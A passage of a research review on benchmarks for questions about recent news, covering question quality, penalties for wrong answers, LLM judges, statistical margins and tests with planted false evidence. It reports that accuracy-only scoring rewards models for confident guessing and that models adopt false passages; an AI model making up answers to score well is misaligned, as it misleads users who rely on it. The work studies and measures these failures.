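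Every question goes through two automatic checks. First, a model answers the question using only the source articles, or replies that they do not contain the answer. Then a model compares the question with the list of rules. People also reviewed a subset of the questions and rejected about 15% of it. The human-verified test set has 200 questions. The makers split the data by date rather than at random, since a random split could put one question about an event in the training set and another in the test set. A release costs them about $700.

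Neither automatic check would catch an error in the articles, because both the question and the check depend on the same text. The choice of outlets therefore matters. The approved list includes Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC, but also Breitbart, The Epoch Times, and the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. This range is less suitable for deciding what is true than for finding out what people are reading. Requiring two outlets to agree on the answer would be a sensible addition.

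### What LiveNewsBench found

The researchers gave 13 models the same search software, with up to five searches and five page visits per question, and an LLM judge compared the answers with the gold answers. For nine of the models they also changed the number of searches or turned search off entirely. These are the percentages correct on the 200 human-verified questions:

| Model | No search | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | Up to 7 |
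|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0 | 48.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (no thinking) | 12.0 | 20.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 84.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 53.5 | 79.0 | 82.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0 | 62.5 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 29.5 | 70.0 | 60.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5 | 22.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
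| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0 | 7.5 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0 | 6.0 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 29.5 |

With up to five searches, Grok 4 scored 82.0%, two larger Qwen3 models scored 61.5% and 60.0%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 11.0%.

LiveNewsBench's new questions were hard to answer from memory, as intended, at least for the models available at the time. Without internet access, every model scored between 3.5% and 21.5%. Seven of the models also took FreshQA without internet access and scored between 55.3% and 74.3% overall, and between 34.4% and 47.4% on its fast-changing questions. This suggests that a fixed list of questions now tests memory more than search.

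Every model did better with seven searches than with one, but scores did not rise at every step in between. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% to 67% when the limit rose from five searches to seven, a drop of 30 questions out of 200, which is too large to be explained by chance. GPT-4.1 fell by six points at the same step, and Gemini 3 Pro lost nearly ten points between three searches and five before gaining fourteen. The makers nevertheless concluded that more searches "consistently" improved performance and took this as confirmation that the questions require several steps.

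It is unclear why allowing a model to search more would make it do worse. Claude and GPT-4.1 could each write at most 4,096 tokens (word fragments), so longer searches might have left them without room to finish. However, DeepSeek without thinking had the same limit and improved slightly. Whatever the reason, a model's score at one search limit is a poor guide to its score at another.

The gains in accuracy from allowing seven searches instead of one also overstate how many steps the questions need. Some open models kept trying to search after they had reached the limit, and the software counted their badly formatted replies as failures. This explains why Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with one search than with none. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 each answered 62.5% of these supposedly Google-proof questions correctly using a single search and the pages they then opened.

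Kimi's low score of 48% at five searches has a similar explanation. In 44% of its samples, it failed to call the search or browsing tool in the correct format, compared with 0.5% for leading models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. If every one of those samples ended in a wrong answer, Kimi got about 86% of the rest right, level with DeepSeek. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since Kimi may have answered a few of the failed samples correctly from memory. The 48% matters to a company that wants to use Kimi in this software, but it is a poor measure of how well Kimi reads the news.

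The researchers also tested two companies' own search services. GPT-5.2's score rose from 74% with the common software to 90% with OpenAI's service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 82% to 40% with Anthropic's. The researchers could not control how many searches the services made, so the results are not a fair comparison of the companies. They could only guess at the causes, which might include the search engine, the instructions, or how familiar each model was with the tools. Still, Claude's 42-point drop is larger than the gap between most of the models in the table, so a search-enabled score is hard to interpret without knowing which search system was used.

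Some of the makers' other conclusions are better supported. They argued that GPT-5.2's score of 90% on the human-verified set shows that the set has few bad questions, which is right unless GPT-5.2 repeated the question writer's mistakes. They also ran six models on the full test set, most of which no person had checked. Scores differed from those on the human-verified set by 0.7 to 5.1 points, and the models ranked in the same order.

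That second result is slightly puzzling, because reviewers had rejected about 15% of the questions they saw. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score went from 82% to 83% on the full set, but it should have dropped to about 70% if the rejected questions had wrong gold answers and the unchecked ones were just as bad. The reviewers were probably rejecting questions mainly for being awkward, vague or too easy, which would lower a model's score less than wrong answers would.

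### The same questions in August 2026

Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), dated 31 August, gives more recent scores. Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI systems, ran four newer models on 1,329 LiveNewsBench questions. Each model answered without search and with results from the search company You.com, and two of them also used their developers' built-in search:

| Model | No search | You.com | Built-in search |
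|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 84.8% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1% | 80.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | 79.2% | – |

(The 1,329 questions contain only 1,129 different ones. The difference is exactly the size of the human-verified set, so Braintrust seems to have counted those questions twice. This shouldn't have changed the percentages much.)

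Without search, GPT-5.6 Terra got half the questions right, more than twice GPT-5.2's share on the human-verified set. The questions were still about events from May to December 2025, which were 8 to 16 months old by August 2026. Terra's accuracy without search fell from 64% on events from May to 34% on events from December, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 29% to 12%.

Terra more likely did better on older events because it had learned about many of them in training than because the questions were easier. If the older questions had been easier to guess, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash should also have done better on them, but they hardly did. With You.com's results, Terra's scores also differed little by month, ranging from 80% to 87%, with the lowest in May.

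What the benchmark measures changes as its events age. You.com's search appeared to add 53 points to Terra's accuracy on events 8 to 9 months old, but only 18 points on events 14 to 16 months old. A developer could honestly publish either number as the gain from adding search. The problem is worse for the current generation of models, because every event in this release falls before the 30 April 2026 cutoff that OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra. A rolling benchmark needs new questions at least as often as companies release new models, and cost is unlikely to prevent this at $700 per benchmark release.

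The old questions were still of some use with search turned on. The four models were 48 points apart without search but less than 6 apart with You.com's results. Claude's earlier poor result of 40% with Anthropic's own search did not recur. Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well with both search systems, so the earlier result may have come from a fault that Anthropic has since fixed, though the newer test also used a different model and different instructions.

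Terra answered 541 questions after a single You.com search and got 91% of them right. When it made five or more searches, it got 49% right. The extra searches probably didn't cause the errors, because a model keeps searching when it hasn't found what it needs. But the pattern supports the view that many of the questions can be answered in one step, and that a long search is often a sign that the model is having difficulty.

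Braintrust asked each system each question once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. It also recommends starting with You.com's search for questions about recent events, which is a reason to be more cautious about its comparison of search providers than about its closed-book results.

### Two thousand questions for four dollars

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OKBench*, tried to remove the wait for a new release by publishing software that lets anyone make a new set of questions from the past 24 hours of news, rather than publishing one official set.

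The software collects articles from 29 outlets through their news feeds. GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions about each article, each with four options, and at least one wrong option should closely resemble the right answer. GPT-4.1 is then prompted again to check that each question doesn't mention the article, gives clear dates, names people and organisations, and avoids vague wording. On 22 March 2025 the process produced 2,350 questions, which cost $2.48 to write and $1.73 to check.

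Computer science students then examined a sample, judging 92% of 200 questions clear and finding that all the gold answers they checked matched the source articles. That is a good result for $4.21, but an answer can match its article and still be wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the software can turn a false or later retracted report into a question.

When everyone can easily write their own questions, no two groups will be using the same ones. Li and colleagues therefore give each set a signature that records the model that wrote the questions, its settings, the date and time, and a random code. They ask researchers to quote the signature with any score and to share the questions. This system is better than LiveNewsBench for testing a model on the morning of its release, but finding out whether this year's models beat last year's would still require everybody to agree on a set.

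Without any articles, the largest models the team highlights from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families scored 54–57% and the smallest scored 27–31%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the questions were about new facts, but larger models had more background information on the stories those facts came from. When given the source article, models with about 4 billion parameters or more scored around 95%, while those with 1 billion or fewer scored only 55–60%.

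Those closed-book scores are far higher than the ones on LiveNewsBench, although the OKBench models were mostly smaller. The main reason is surely that OKBench's questions are multiple choice, which lets a model eliminate wrong answers, while LiveNewsBench requires it to produce its own. Closed-book scores from the two benchmarks therefore can't be compared. Questions without options are a better test of what a model will tell its users. Li and colleagues also offer a version of OKBench without options, and found similar trends with it.

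The retrieval results are encouraging, but the task was much easier than searching the web. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 93.5% when a simple keyword search gave it three passages from that day's articles. The collection was small and, by design, always contained the article from which GPT-4.1 had written the question. Accuracy fell only to 91.2% when the team added nine more days of news, but the larger collection still held just ten days of articles from 29 outlets, far less than a web search would cover.

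### How questions go wrong

The most common fault in these questions is that people or models can guess the answer. One LiveNewsBench question asked which US agency had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock. Many leading models correctly answered the CIA without search. They could have guessed this without having read about the strike, because the CIA has a long history of covert operations abroad and few agencies are plausible. LiveNewsBench found the problem by reading the correct answers that models had given offline, a simple check worth copying.

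OKBench has a version of this problem, since a question written from a new article can still ask about an old fact. Its human reviewers rejected a question about when George Foreman was born, because his death was news that week but his birth date was not. But the examples that Li and colleagues present as typical output include a question about the year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed (1957). GPT-4.1 was instructed to write questions that only a reader of the article could answer, but the automatic check could not have caught questions that broke this rule, because it was not one of the four things GPT-4.1 checked afterwards.

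Testers could drop every question that some model answers correctly without search. This works for facts like Foreman's birthday, but it would also remove fair questions with predictable outcomes. For example, a model may well guess the result of an election that the favourite wins. Without such questions, the test would contain only surprises. It would also be harder for the models that testers used to filter the questions. A better approach is to keep the predictable events and ask about a detail, such as the winner's share of the vote.

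Answers that change are harder to spot, because the question looks fine when it is written. LiveNewsBench instructs GPT-5.1 to avoid figures such as the number of victims of a disaster, and to label each answer by how likely it is to change. These instructions seem to have only partly worked. Braintrust found that disasters and accidents were the hardest category, with 74.6% correct using You.com's results, compared with 88.1% for sport. It noted that many of the disaster questions asked for casualty or damage figures that had changed as the story developed.

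When different systems agree on an answer that differs from the gold answer, it is a sign that the gold answer is wrong or outdated. One question asked how many more seats the party Forum for Democracy won in the 2025 Dutch election than in 2023. Every system Braintrust tested said the party had gone from three seats to seven, an increase of four, but the gold answer was three. GPT-5.1 may have used an article published before the count was complete, or made an arithmetic mistake. Braintrust sensibly recommends that a person review any question where the systems agree with each other but not with the gold answer.

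OKBench adds phrases such as "as of February 26, 2025" to questions so that a later change doesn't make the answer wrong. But a question with a date can still be unclear. OKBench's reviewers rejected one that asked on what date Pope Francis "was admitted to the hospital as of March 22, 2025". He had gone into hospital in earlier years too, and the question didn't specify which stay.

Professional writers also make such mistakes. The RealTimeQA question about a head of state who had resigned was unfair to any system that took it literally, because Boris Johnson was the UK's head of government in July 2022 and the Queen was its head of state. Most people would have understood that the expected answer was Johnson. A model that replied that no head of state had resigned that week might have been making a reasonable correction, but it would have received no credit on a multiple-choice test.

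Making questions harder can also make them strange. One LiveNewsBench question requires adding the number of service games Carlos Alcaraz lost on the way to one US Open title to the number of sets he played in winning another. Another requires subtracting the number of defendants in the Gisèle Pelicot trial from the number of military personnel in a Bastille Day parade. Such questions force a model to find two facts, and Braintrust found that combined or arithmetical questions were about 13 points harder than simple ones, even with search. But people are unlikely to ask them, and a low score on them doesn't mean that a chatbot would fail to answer a simple question, such as who won the US Open.

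When a language model writes the questions, it chooses which facts in an article to ask about and how to phrase the questions. These choices may also make the questions easier for that model and for others from the same company. If the same model checks the questions, as GPT-4.1 does in OKBench, it can miss its own mistakes.

LiveNewsBench shows little sign that models gain a large advantage when a model from the same company writes the questions. GPT-5.1 wrote them, but when the models used the same search software, GPT-5.2 finished behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and both versions of DeepSeek V3.2. Without search, GPT-5.2 came first, but only one point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. This isn't a proper test, because the ranking doesn't show how GPT-5.2 would have done on questions by another author. A tester could have models from two companies write questions about the same articles, then check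 whether each company's models do relatively better on the questions their own company's model wrote.

One batch of questions may be harder than another, which is a serious problem for a benchmark designed to replace its questions. *NeoQA* used the weekly quizzes to show that GPT-4 Turbo's closed-book accuracy declined over time, but warned that differences between the questions might explain part of the decline. It still considered lost knowledge the main cause, because all the models it tested showed the same downward trend. But harder questions would also lower every model's accuracy, so the shared trend would be stronger evidence if the models had very different training cutoffs.

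A change in the mix of topics can shift scores enough to hide differences between models. Braintrust's average scores were 88.1% for sport and 74.6% for disasters. At those rates, a batch of 70 sport questions and 30 disaster questions has an expected score of 84.1%. If a month with many earthquakes reversed the proportions, the expected score would be 78.7% for the same models. That drop of 5.4 points is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of the four models with You.com's search.

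Matching the mix of subjects from one batch to the next would remove some of this variation, but not differences within a subject. It is more reliable to run at least one unchanged model on every batch, as Kasai and colleagues did with their six systems. If a new model scores 5 points lower than its predecessor did a month earlier, and the unchanged model has also dropped by 5 points, the questions probably got harder. This comparison works best when the unchanged model answers without access to outside sources and its training cutoff is well before both batches. With search turned on, changes in the search engine or the web may affect the score even if the model is the same.

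## Scoring right answers, wrong answers and refusals

Most benchmarks give a model one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model asked who won an election held after its training cutoff therefore loses nothing by guessing. If its guess has a 5% chance of being right, it earns 0.05 points on average, compared with zero for abstaining.

### The incentive to guess

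Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this way of scoring is a main reason models still make things up. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. Nature published a revised version in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Kalai and colleagues start with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Even if every document were true, the model would still produce some falsehoods. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text. But a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other facts, so a model that has never seen it can only produce a plausible date. In a simplified setting, they prove that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays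 appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This share matters because it is a good estimate of how much the model has not seen at all, and events after the training cutoff are an extreme case of what it has not seen.

Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think this often fails because developers choose between models by accuracy. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined from popular leaderboards gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

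Their example uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini now answered almost all the questions it had declined before, about 62% of the set, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 points, so its guesses on those questions were right about one time in ten.

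### A penalty for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to take points off for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Let *p* be the chance that a model's answer is right, and *L* the number of points it loses if the answer is wrong. A right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than *t* confident can set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty, which gives

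*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

With this penalty, the expected score from answering is (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 0.5, three at 0.75 and nine at 0.9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as two, which the published version corrects.) At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, and the score is ordinary accuracy.

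Suppose three systems answer the same 100 questions about post-cutoff events. System A always guesses, B usually abstains, and C can search the web.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Abstained | 0 | 85 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | 20% | 67% | 84% |
| Score at *t* = 0.5 (wrong answer costs 1) | −60 | 5 | 65 |
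| Score at *t* = 0.75 (wrong answer costs 3) | −220 | −5 | 35 |

A's accuracy is twice B's. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, A scores 20 − 80*L* and B scores 10 − 5*L*, so A is ahead only if *L* is less than about 0.13. It is hard to think of a news question where a made-up answer does so little harm, though that might be true in a pub quiz.

B isn't especially cautious either. At *t* = 0.75 it scores −5, worse than a system that never answers, because only 67% of the answers it gave were right. A system's score is positive only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above *t*. C's accuracy is 84%, so its score is positive at *t* = 0.75, but at 0.9 it would be −55. C is easily the best of the three for most purposes, but someone who needs to be 90% sure should want it to abstain more.

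No single threshold suits every user, so the three counts at the top of the table are the most useful results a tester can publish. Readers can use them to apply their own penalty.

### Objections to the incentive argument

The way a benchmark scores wrong answers and refusals still matters when systems can search, even if a system that can look up nearly everything rarely needs to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer however well a system searches. C, for example, failed to find the right answer to 20 questions and gave a wrong one to 15 of them. A benchmark that measures only accuracy would give C's developer no reason to prefer refusals to those wrong answers.

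A better objection is that guessing may have other causes. The experiments by Kalai and colleagues all use finished models. They show that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models came from developers trying to raise accuracy scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about benchmarks and adds that the people who rate replies during training often prefer confident, fluent ones. Changing the benchmarks would not change that preference.

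*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models' internal numbers separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Components that pushed towards answering acted in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. These findings describe how a model comes to answer, not why training made it that way, so they are compatible with the incentive argument. They suggest that some models contain information about when to abstain but fail to use it.

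Someone also has to choose the penalty for a wrong answer, and some wrong answers do more harm than others. In Kalai and colleagues' examples, a made-up capacity limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up meaning for an acronym. They propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an *open rubric*, and adding such versions to the benchmarks that developers already care about. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so the test becomes fairer but less like real use.

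They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. Each model answered as usual, then through a simple safeguard that produced two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. The table gives average scores per question without and then with the safeguard:

| Model | Accuracy | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
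| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When wrong answers were penalized, the safeguard raised every score. The middle column shows that this happened even when the models weren't told about the penalty, so whether the safeguard is worthwhile depends more on the penalty than on the open rubric. Stating the penalty did help the models without the safeguard, especially Grok 4. But at penalties of three and nine, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

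### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be reacting only to the mention of abstaining, not to the rule itself. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the two effects in four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each tested at three stages of training. It used questions from two older general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and PopQA.

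With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Moon then added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, though they should have abstained more. A tester who saw only the jump from 20% to 91% could easily have concluded that the models were abstaining based on how likely they were to be right.

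The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, so Moon's result may not apply to them. That result is still a good reason to test a model at several thresholds before concluding that it can judge when to abstain.

Moon also tried having software decide whether to release the model's answer. The software asked the model whether its answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if that probability was above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. But when Moon set up the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, a different set of questions, the results at 0.75 were worse than never answering. A developer who tunes such a filter on old facts should therefore check it again on recent news.

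### What AbstentionBench and AA-Omniscience count

As Moon describes it, AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) measures abstention on unanswerable questions, so a model fails by giving any answer. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of large-scale tests of this kind, even leading models do not abstain reliably. The difficult questions include those about unknown futures and those with false premises or missing context, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solves the problem. Questions about post-cutoff events are different because they usually have answers. Abstaining on them is right for a model working closed-book, but disappointing from a model that could search for the answer.

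*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has 6,000 answerable questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models work without outside sources and are told to answer only if confident. An LLM judge puts each reply in one of four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the correct answer is 24.8, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and saying that one would have to check a table counts as not attempted.

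The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This is the scoring rule at *t* = 0.5, with partial answers treated like abstentions. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that scored zero by refusing every question would have ranked fourth.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of replies that were not fully correct, including abstentions. The rate would be 100% for system A, about 6% for B and 75% (15 of 20) for C. It is easy to misread as how often a user gets a wrong answer, which for C is 15% of the time. A system that refuses every question would score zero, the best possible rate.

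The current version dates from October 2026. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 48 and Fable 5.1 third with 46. Some simple arithmetic on the published figures gives the approximate ones here:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
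| Accuracy | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | about 22% | about 5% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score (wrong answer costs 1) | 46 | 54 |
| Score if a wrong answer cost 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Fable has the better score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. With a penalty of three, it scores barely higher than a model that never answers. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable, because the instructions included no such penalty and the model might have abstained more if they had.

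These scores provide little direct evidence of how reliable models are on news. In the original version, fewer than 2% of the questions had answers that first became available in 2025, so the test mostly measures specialist knowledge. It does show which models tend to guess when they lack the answer, which also matters for events after the cutoff. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the company's main index, so a penalty for wrong answers now affects a general ranking, roughly as Kalai and colleagues wanted.

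### Checking the judge

All these counts depend on how replies are graded. The simplest method is to look for an exact match with the gold answer, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a correct reply can fail to match because the list of accepted answers is incomplete. Most tests therefore use an LLM judge, which researchers can check by having people grade a sample of the same replies.

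Moon did this with 300 replies, labelling them without seeing which model wrote them or how the judge had graded them. A Claude model served as a second rater. On 240 replies picked at random, the main judge agreed with the final labels 97.1% of the time, and a simpler program that matched text against the accepted answers agreed 83.8% of the time. The other 60 were replies on which the judge and the program had disagreed. The judge was right on 86.7% of these and the program on 10%. Disputed cases like these are worth adding because a random sample contains few replies that are hard to grade.

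The program had particular trouble with refusals because it looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence, and more than a third of the replies the judge counted as abstentions had none there. A model may write a paragraph of background without committing to an answer. Graders then have to decide whether that is an abstention or a failed attempt, and this decision matters more when wrong answers are penalized.

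The same is true of any grading mistake. When a wrong answer loses three points, marking one as right raises the score by four. If the judge did this to two of B's five wrong answers, B's score at *t* = 0.75 would go from −5 to 3, and B would appear worth using when refusing every question would be better. Testers should therefore report how often the judge marks wrong answers as right, as well as an overall agreement figure such as 97%.

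To get reliable labels, Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked 29 models about his own life, where he could spot any invention himself. He then tested whether LLM judges could find the errors he had identified. The best judge reached an F1 score of 0.93, a measure that falls both when a judge misses errors and when it reports ones that aren't there. His biography is a favourable case, because the person checking a judge on a developing news story may not know the right answer.

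Judges also change. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade its index in August, scores rose slightly but the rankings stayed largely the same. Anyone comparing scores across such a change should regrade the old replies with the new judge.

### How much a small test can show

Even with perfect grading, a score depends on which questions the testers happened to write. If a model gets 160 of 200 questions right, the usual estimate of the 95% margin of error is

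1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055,

or about 5.5 points either way. The model's accuracy on all the questions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

This formula assumes that the questions are independent, but five questions about the same earthquake are not, since a model that doesn't know about the earthquake will probably miss all five. A set of 200 questions about 40 events can therefore have a much wider margin of error than a set of 200 questions about 200 events.

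When two models answer the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better. Suppose one model gets 160 of 200 right and another gets 168. If they differ on only 12 questions and the second model is right on 10 of them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If they differ on 40 and the second model is right on 24, chance would do so about 27% of the time. The gap is four percentage points in both cases, so testers should publish the results for each question.

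Penalties for wrong answers widen the margins of error. C's accuracy of 80% on 100 questions has a margin of about 8 points, but its score of 35 at *t* = 0.75 has a margin of about 28. B's score of −5 has a margin of about 15, so a real test of that size could not establish that B did worse than it would have by refusing every question. Measuring C's penalised score to within 5.5 points would take roughly 2,600 questions.

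Percentages can hide how small a test is. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, reports that telling two older OpenAI models to abstain when evidence was lacking made each refuse 10% of answerable questions, which was one question out of ten. The true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. A different safeguard caused no wrong refusals on the same ten questions, but its true rate could still be as high as about 31%. The test therefore can't establish which safeguard refuses too often.

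Asking the same questions again does not solve this. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each and found that each model's score hardly varied between runs. A single run is therefore enough for those 6,000 questions, but the repeated runs don't show what the models would have scored on a different 6,000.

### Comparing batches of different questions

Suppose an old model scores 80% on 200 questions from February and a new one scores 76% on 200 questions from March. The difference has a margin of error of about 8 points from sampling alone, so the new model may be no worse. The March questions may also have been harder. A larger sample would not fix that, but running the same unchanged model on both batches can reveal it.

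One such model may not be enough, because its drop in score is itself an estimate from two samples. If its score drops from 80% to 75%, the tester can add five points to the new model's score, which would put the new model one point ahead of the old one. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, the margin of error on this corrected difference would be about 11 points, wider than before the correction. The margin is narrower if the models tend to miss the same questions, as they usually do.

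The models tested on both versions should also range from weak to strong, because harder questions do not lower every score equally. A score already near zero has little room to fall. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to produce version 1.1 of its test, most models' scores fell, although the models had not got worse. The company shows both versions' scores for the same models, so readers can see how much each score changed.

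It used the same approach to compare the questions it publishes with those it keeps private. Across 86 models, average scores on the two sets differed by 0.2 points, and both sets ranked the models in nearly the same order (correlation 0.991). Few makers of news tests could afford to run 86 models on every batch of questions, but half a dozen models, ranging from weak to strong, would reveal most large changes in difficulty.

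## Testing how models use true, false, outdated and missing evidence

When a chatbot that can search the web gets last week's news wrong, the answer alone doesn't show whether the search failed or the model misread the results. Repeating the test a week later won't settle this, because the search will probably return different pages.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents that people have checked. Some support the answers, and others look relevant but don't help. Researchers can change only the search program and see how much the score changes.

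A more direct method is to give the model the right document. If it then correctly answers a question it had got wrong, it can evidently read the document, so the earlier error had another cause. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 4,097 questions about public services in the US, Canada and Australia, each based on one official web page. With a shared search engine, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78% and GPT-5.4 73%, while five people using ordinary search averaged 93% on a sample of 150 questions.

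The researchers then supplied the official page and compared the results with each model's search log. This let them tell whether each error occurred because the model never searched, missed the page, found it but didn't rely on it, or misunderstood it. They attributed 72% of all errors to retrieval, close to the share Suzgun and colleagues found for news.

Testers have to deliberately supply bad evidence to find out how a model handles it, because a correct page can only show how well the model reads good evidence.

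### Three passages for every question

*FutureBench*, by Yi-Cheng Lai and Hen-Hsen Huang, has 3,629 questions about dated events. (An unrelated forecasting benchmark has the same name.) Half the events happened between January 2020 and April 2024, before the cutoffs of the models tested on them. The other half happened between November 2024 and April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study.

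Each model first answered every question closed-book, which showed what it could answer from training alone. It then answered with each of three similar-length passages, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote in the style of a news report. The true passage supports the gold answer, the false one supports a plausible wrong answer, and the insufficient one doesn't settle the question.

The false passages need to be well written. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), early studies replaced one name with another and found that models tended to stick to what they remembered. Later work found that models readily accepted false evidence when it was coherent and convincing.

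Under the main prompt, called Baseline, the model could use both the passage and its own knowledge. If they conflicted, it had to give the answer it believed, and if neither was enough, it had to abstain. These are the results, in percent:

| Model | Closed-book accuracy, post-cutoff | False-answer adoption, post-cutoff | False-answer adoption, pre-cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.8 | 94.1 | 82.1 |
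| DeepSeek V3 | 1.3 | 93.4 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.6 | 92.0 | 42.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.8 | 88.8 | 80.8 |
| o4-mini | 10.0 | 80.5 | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8 | 71.6 | not tested |

The models knew almost nothing about events after their training cutoff and adopted 72–94% of the planted answers about them. This is hard to call unreasonable, since a person who had heard nothing about an event would probably also believe a single sober news report of it. The figures measure how vulnerable a model is when its only source is wrong, more than how well it reasons.

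GPT-5.1 and o4-mini resisted the false answers far more often on pre-cutoff events, where they had something to compare the passage with. GPT-5.1 had answered 78% of those questions correctly closed-book. It adopted the false answer on 33% of the questions it had got right and on 76% of the rest. By comparison, DeepSeek V3 adopted the false answer on 63% of the questions it had got right closed-book.

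A developer who tested GPT-5.1 with false documents about older events would therefore have badly overestimated its resistance to false news. This is a good reason to test models on events they have not learned about, even when the aim is to study how models use the documents they are given.

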